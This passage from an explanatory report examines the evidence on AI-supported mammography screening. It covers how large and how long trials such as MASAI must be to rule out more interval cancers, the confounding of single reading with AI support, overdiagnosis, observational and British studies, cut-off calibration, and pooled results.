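| **20%** | **35** | **470** | **270,000** |
| 10% | 18 | 1,730 | 980,000 |

A trial with MASAI's 20% non-inferiority margin would therefore need about 540,000 women, five times as many as MASAI had. If AI-supported reading and double reading had the same true effect, a trial of MASAI's size would have only about a 23% chance of showing non-inferiority. MASAI was about the right size to rule out a 50% increase.

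Lång and colleagues expected 100,000 women to give at least 80% power to show that the ratio was at most 1.2. If there were no true difference between the groups, that power would require more than nine interval cancers per 1,000 women, about five times the rate the trial observed. The sample is large enough at the observed rate if AI prevents about a quarter of interval cancers. The researchers may have expected a benefit of that size, which would be reasonable for a system that helps to find cancers, but they don't state the true ratio they assumed. At the observed rate, the same sample size would be too small for an organisation that expects lighter review only to do no harm.

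Even a study of half a million women could miss a large increase in reading errors, because most interval cancers aren't reading errors. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If lighter reading affects only these cancers, a 20% rise in all interval cancers would mean that such misses had risen by 67–100%. The trial's upper limit of 1.18 is therefore good evidence against a large increase in interval cancers but much weaker evidence about reading errors.

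The formula works for any rare harm, including harm from other kinds of decision. In the invented example from the first section, full review of 70,000 cases a year led to 28 harms, or 0.4 per 1,000 cases. To rule out a 20% increase in that rate, the organisation would need about 1.2 million cases in each group, and collecting them would take more than 33 years.

A large increase in harm takes much less time to detect. In the same example, lighter review raised harms from 28 to 70 a year when the AI was wrong in 2% of cases. If the organisation randomly assigned half of one year's cases to full review and half to lighter review, it would expect 14 harms under full review and 35 under lighter review, and would have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. So a single organisation can often detect that lighter review is very harmful, but it can seldom show that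 it is nearly harmless.

### Why the answer takes years

MASAI published its interval cancer results four years and nine months after the first woman enrolled. Enrolment took 20 months. The researchers then had to wait two years for cancers to appear in the last women enrolled, and they allowed six more months for the cancer registry to record them all. The trial registration lists time frames of 15 months for detection rates and 43 months for interval cancers.

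At MASAI's pace, enrolling 540,000 women would take more than eight years. Adding sites or pooling several trials could shorten this. Five trials of MASAI's size would together have about 440 interval cancers per group, close to the number needed. But in early 2026 MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, so there were no other results to pool with it.

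A longer gap between screens reduces the number of women a study needs but delays its results. In the UK, where women have a mammogram every three years, one large dataset contains 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women over 39 months. At that rate, about 160,000 women per group would be enough, but the results would arrive more than a year later than with two years of follow-up.

AI systems also change during follow-up. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Single reading of the other examinations should be safer with version 2.1, because they include fewer visible cancers. The share of interval cancers with a top score hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). The trial's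 result probably applies to the newer version too, but the trial alone cannot show that.

Showing an effect on deaths would take longer still. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* finds no direct evidence yet that AI-supported screening improves survival. For a sense of scale, the University of Oxford's *AgeX* describes a trial in England that tested offering breast screening to a wider age range. The trial randomised 4.5 million women between 2009 and 2020, and its follow-up lasts until 2033.

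### Two changes at once

As in the Danish programme, one radiologist instead of two read most examinations in MASAI's AI group. Radiologists also saw the AI's risk scores and marks, so the trial measured only the combined effect of the two changes.

The AI group in MASAI had 82 interval cancers instead of 93, but this result doesn't separate the effect of losing the second reader from the effect of the AI's help. Losing the second reader might have caused no extra interval cancers while the AI's help prevented 11, or it might have caused 15 while the AI's help prevented 26. In the second case, a programme would do better to keep both readers and give them the AI as well. An organisation that removes a reviewer without improving the remaining reviewer's tools can't rely on MASAI's result.

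The scores may also have changed how radiologists read the scans. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping the radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But because of the low-prevalence effect, radiologists might also miss more of the cancers in low-risk scans.

In the safety check, single readers found six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. We don't know how many more a second reader would have found. If about 55% of interval cancers had scores below 10, as earlier studies of this version suggest, then around 45 of the AI group's 82 interval cancers were in women whose mammograms had only one reader. A 20% increase in interval cancers among these women would be seven or eight cases, far too few to detect.

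A trial would need more groups to separate the effects of the two changes. For example, in one group, two readers with AI support could read every examination. In another, the AI's scores could determine the number of readers, but the readers would not see any scores or marks. Each group would need enough interval cancers of its own, which would make an already large trial considerably larger.

### A trial without a growing queue

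MASAI did not vary the backlog. Radiologists at a single centre read for both groups, so the trial compared reduced and full reading under roughly the same workload. It shows how well one reader did in that centre's ordinary conditions, not at the end of a long shift with hundreds of examinations waiting.

The study also does not show what happens when a whole programme changes. The radiologists still spent about half of their sessions double-reading without AI, which may have kept them in practice. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read examinations alone. Lång and colleagues warn that people could rely on AI too much over time. A programme with newer staff, or one that has used single reading for several years, might get worse results.

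### Better sensitivity or more harmless cancers

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant (p = 0.031), which makes it look like stronger evidence than the interval cancers. The researchers calculated both figures from the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers:

**338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%, and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%**

Randomisation should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, but the AI group has 420 known cancers and the control group 355. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining difference of 65 is probably due to a mixture of chance, cancers that would have come to light after the follow-up ended, and overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused any trouble.

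Overdiagnosis raises sensitivity even when it helps no one. If AI had found 100 additional harmless tumours in the control group and changed nothing else, sensitivity there would have risen from 73.8% to 79.6%. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group. If screening with AI had found only those 11 extra cancers, its sensitivity would be about 77%.

The details are fairly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found 270 invasive cancers in the AI group and 217 in the control group, and most of the additional ones were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The number of in situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue, rose from 45 to 68. About half of that increase was in the most aggressive grade, and there was no increase in the least aggressive grade, where overtreatment is most likely. The next round of screening should give a clearer answer,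 because if AI found dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI group then.

### The case for adoption

Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider adopting AI-supported screening. They base this on the combined results, which show fewer readings, more cancers found, no increase in false alarms, and no large rise in interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or more advanced (38 compared with 48). Gommers said in a statement quoted by AJMC, a health care news publisher, that AI could free radiologists for other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times for patients.

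This is a sensible argument for a programme that can't find enough radiologists, since the alternative to single reading may be a long queue. But the time saved would be modest. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that reading mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' work at Norway's breast centres, so halving it would free 4.5%. Assessing a woman who has been called back takes much longer than reading her mammograms, so if the share of women called back rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%, the extra assessments would use up all the time saved. In MASAI, that share was only slightly higher with AI, at 2.1% compared with 1.9%.

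Some accounts of the trial claim more than it showed. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, also claims a 12% reduction in its announcement *MASAI RCT* (2026), along with 27% fewer aggressive cancers. But the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and if AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. The 27% comes from comparing 43 cancers with 59, for which the earlier calculation gives a ratio between 0.49 and 1.08.

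Independent experts have been mostly positive. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, calls the 12% reduction clinically relevant and says the saved time could go to complex cases. He also notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and did not assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a panel of cancer prevention experts describes the reduction as non-significant, but still expects AI to have a role in screening and thinks the additional cancers reflect a real benefit more than overdiagnosis.

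### A larger study without randomisation

Germany's PRAIM study had more than four times as many women as MASAI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 examinations from 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each chose whether to use the AI software. The software labelled some examinations "normal" and raised an alert if the radiologist cleared one that it had classed as highly suspicious. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its readers had used the software.

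After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%. Radiologists had used the software more often for examinations that the AI classified as normal, so the AI group contained fewer women likely to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues could correct for this because the AI had scored everyone, including women whose radiologists never saw the score. They can't rule out that radiologists' decisions to use the software also depended on factors missing from the data.

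Overdiagnosis is a greater worry here than in Sweden, because in situ cancers rose by 67.6% while invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, an increase that could be due to chance.

PRAIM didn't reduce the number of readers, but it gives some evidence of how people treat examinations that AI has labelled normal. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label. Some of this difference is appropriate, because normal examinations are easier. Among the examinations that the AI classified as normal, readers found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group (0.23 per 1,000), where nobody saw the label.

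If the label caused the whole difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. They also found 204 cancers after accepting one of the AI's alerts, although they might have found some without it. The difference is only just larger than chance would easily explain, and radiologists may have used the software for easier cases. In both groups, they sent about 5% of these examinations for discussion, which suggests they hadn't stopped looking. Still, a programme that labels cases as safe should check this figure in its own data.

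The published PRAIM results cover detection and recall but not interval cancers. If German women had interval cancers at the Swedish control group's rate, the two groups would have about 460 and 350. With equal rates, those numbers would give an upper limit of about 1.15, which is within a 20% margin. Linking the study to cancer registries could therefore give a much more precise answer than MASAI, but the answer would depend on how well the adjustment accounts for the radiologists' choices. It would also provide little evidence about single reading. Most women in the early Danish results did have a single reader, but those results compare detection and false alarms, not interval cancers.

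### British evaluations and the choice of cut-off

The Scottish GEMINI study, the source of the simulated triage schemes in the first section, shows how much the saving depends on a programme's rules. It modelled 17 ways of using AI for 10,889 women. In the main one, the AI replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy, and people reviewed the case again when the AI was suspicious but two readers were not. People actually carried out this extra review for 1,345 women and found 11 more cancers.

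According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the main scheme would have saved 31% of readings if one person did the extra checks, 25% with two and 19% with three. Three-year results on interval cancers were not yet available. At typical British rates, this group would have only about 30 interval cancers, too few to be much use for judging small differences in safety.

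Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on the old mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. They followed the records for 39 months to include interval cancers and those found at the next screen. With this follow-up, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found. Only the follow-up differed between the AI's two figures, so a sensitivity figure means little without its follow-up period.

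The AI flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer. In 58% of those cases it pointed to the exact spot, so it gave a potentially useful warning for about 15% of interval cancers. The warning would have helped only if a radiologist believed it. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader, radiologists did 46% fewer initial readings and overall reading time fell by 32%, although disagreements that needed a further reader rose by 60%.

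Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 London sites, without letting it influence anyone's care. At the two services involved, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its cut-off using mammograms from 2016, and both the patients and the equipment had changed since. After about two weeks they adjusted the cut-off, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In a live programme, the original setting would have sent radiologists many extra cases. A cut-off that flagged too few women would have been more dangerous, because more cancers would have been among the cases that get the least review, and there would have been no extra work to alert anyone.

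### Pooling the studies

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 studies published up to the end of 2025, a month before MASAI's interval cancer results came out. In five studies without randomisation, screening with AI found 1.22 times as many cancers as standard reading (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.37). In three trials that randomised women or had AI and radiologists read the same examinations, the ratio was 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55).

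Ciurescu and colleagues think confounding could explain why the non-randomised studies show larger and more precise gains. The evidence for this is thin, since the two ranges overlap almost completely and MASAI, the randomised trial, had a higher ratio than either average. Their other main conclusion has better support. AI accuracy varied so much between studies that a new programme can't assume it will get the average result, so it needs to test the system on its own patients first.

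Such a local test can show within weeks whether the cut-off is badly wrong, as it did in London. But it can't settle the question about interval cancers, because a programme that screens 50,000 women a year would need almost 11 years to examine 540,000 and at least two more to follow the last of them. Programmes that use similar rules for lighter reading would get an answer much sooner by combining their interval cancer records.
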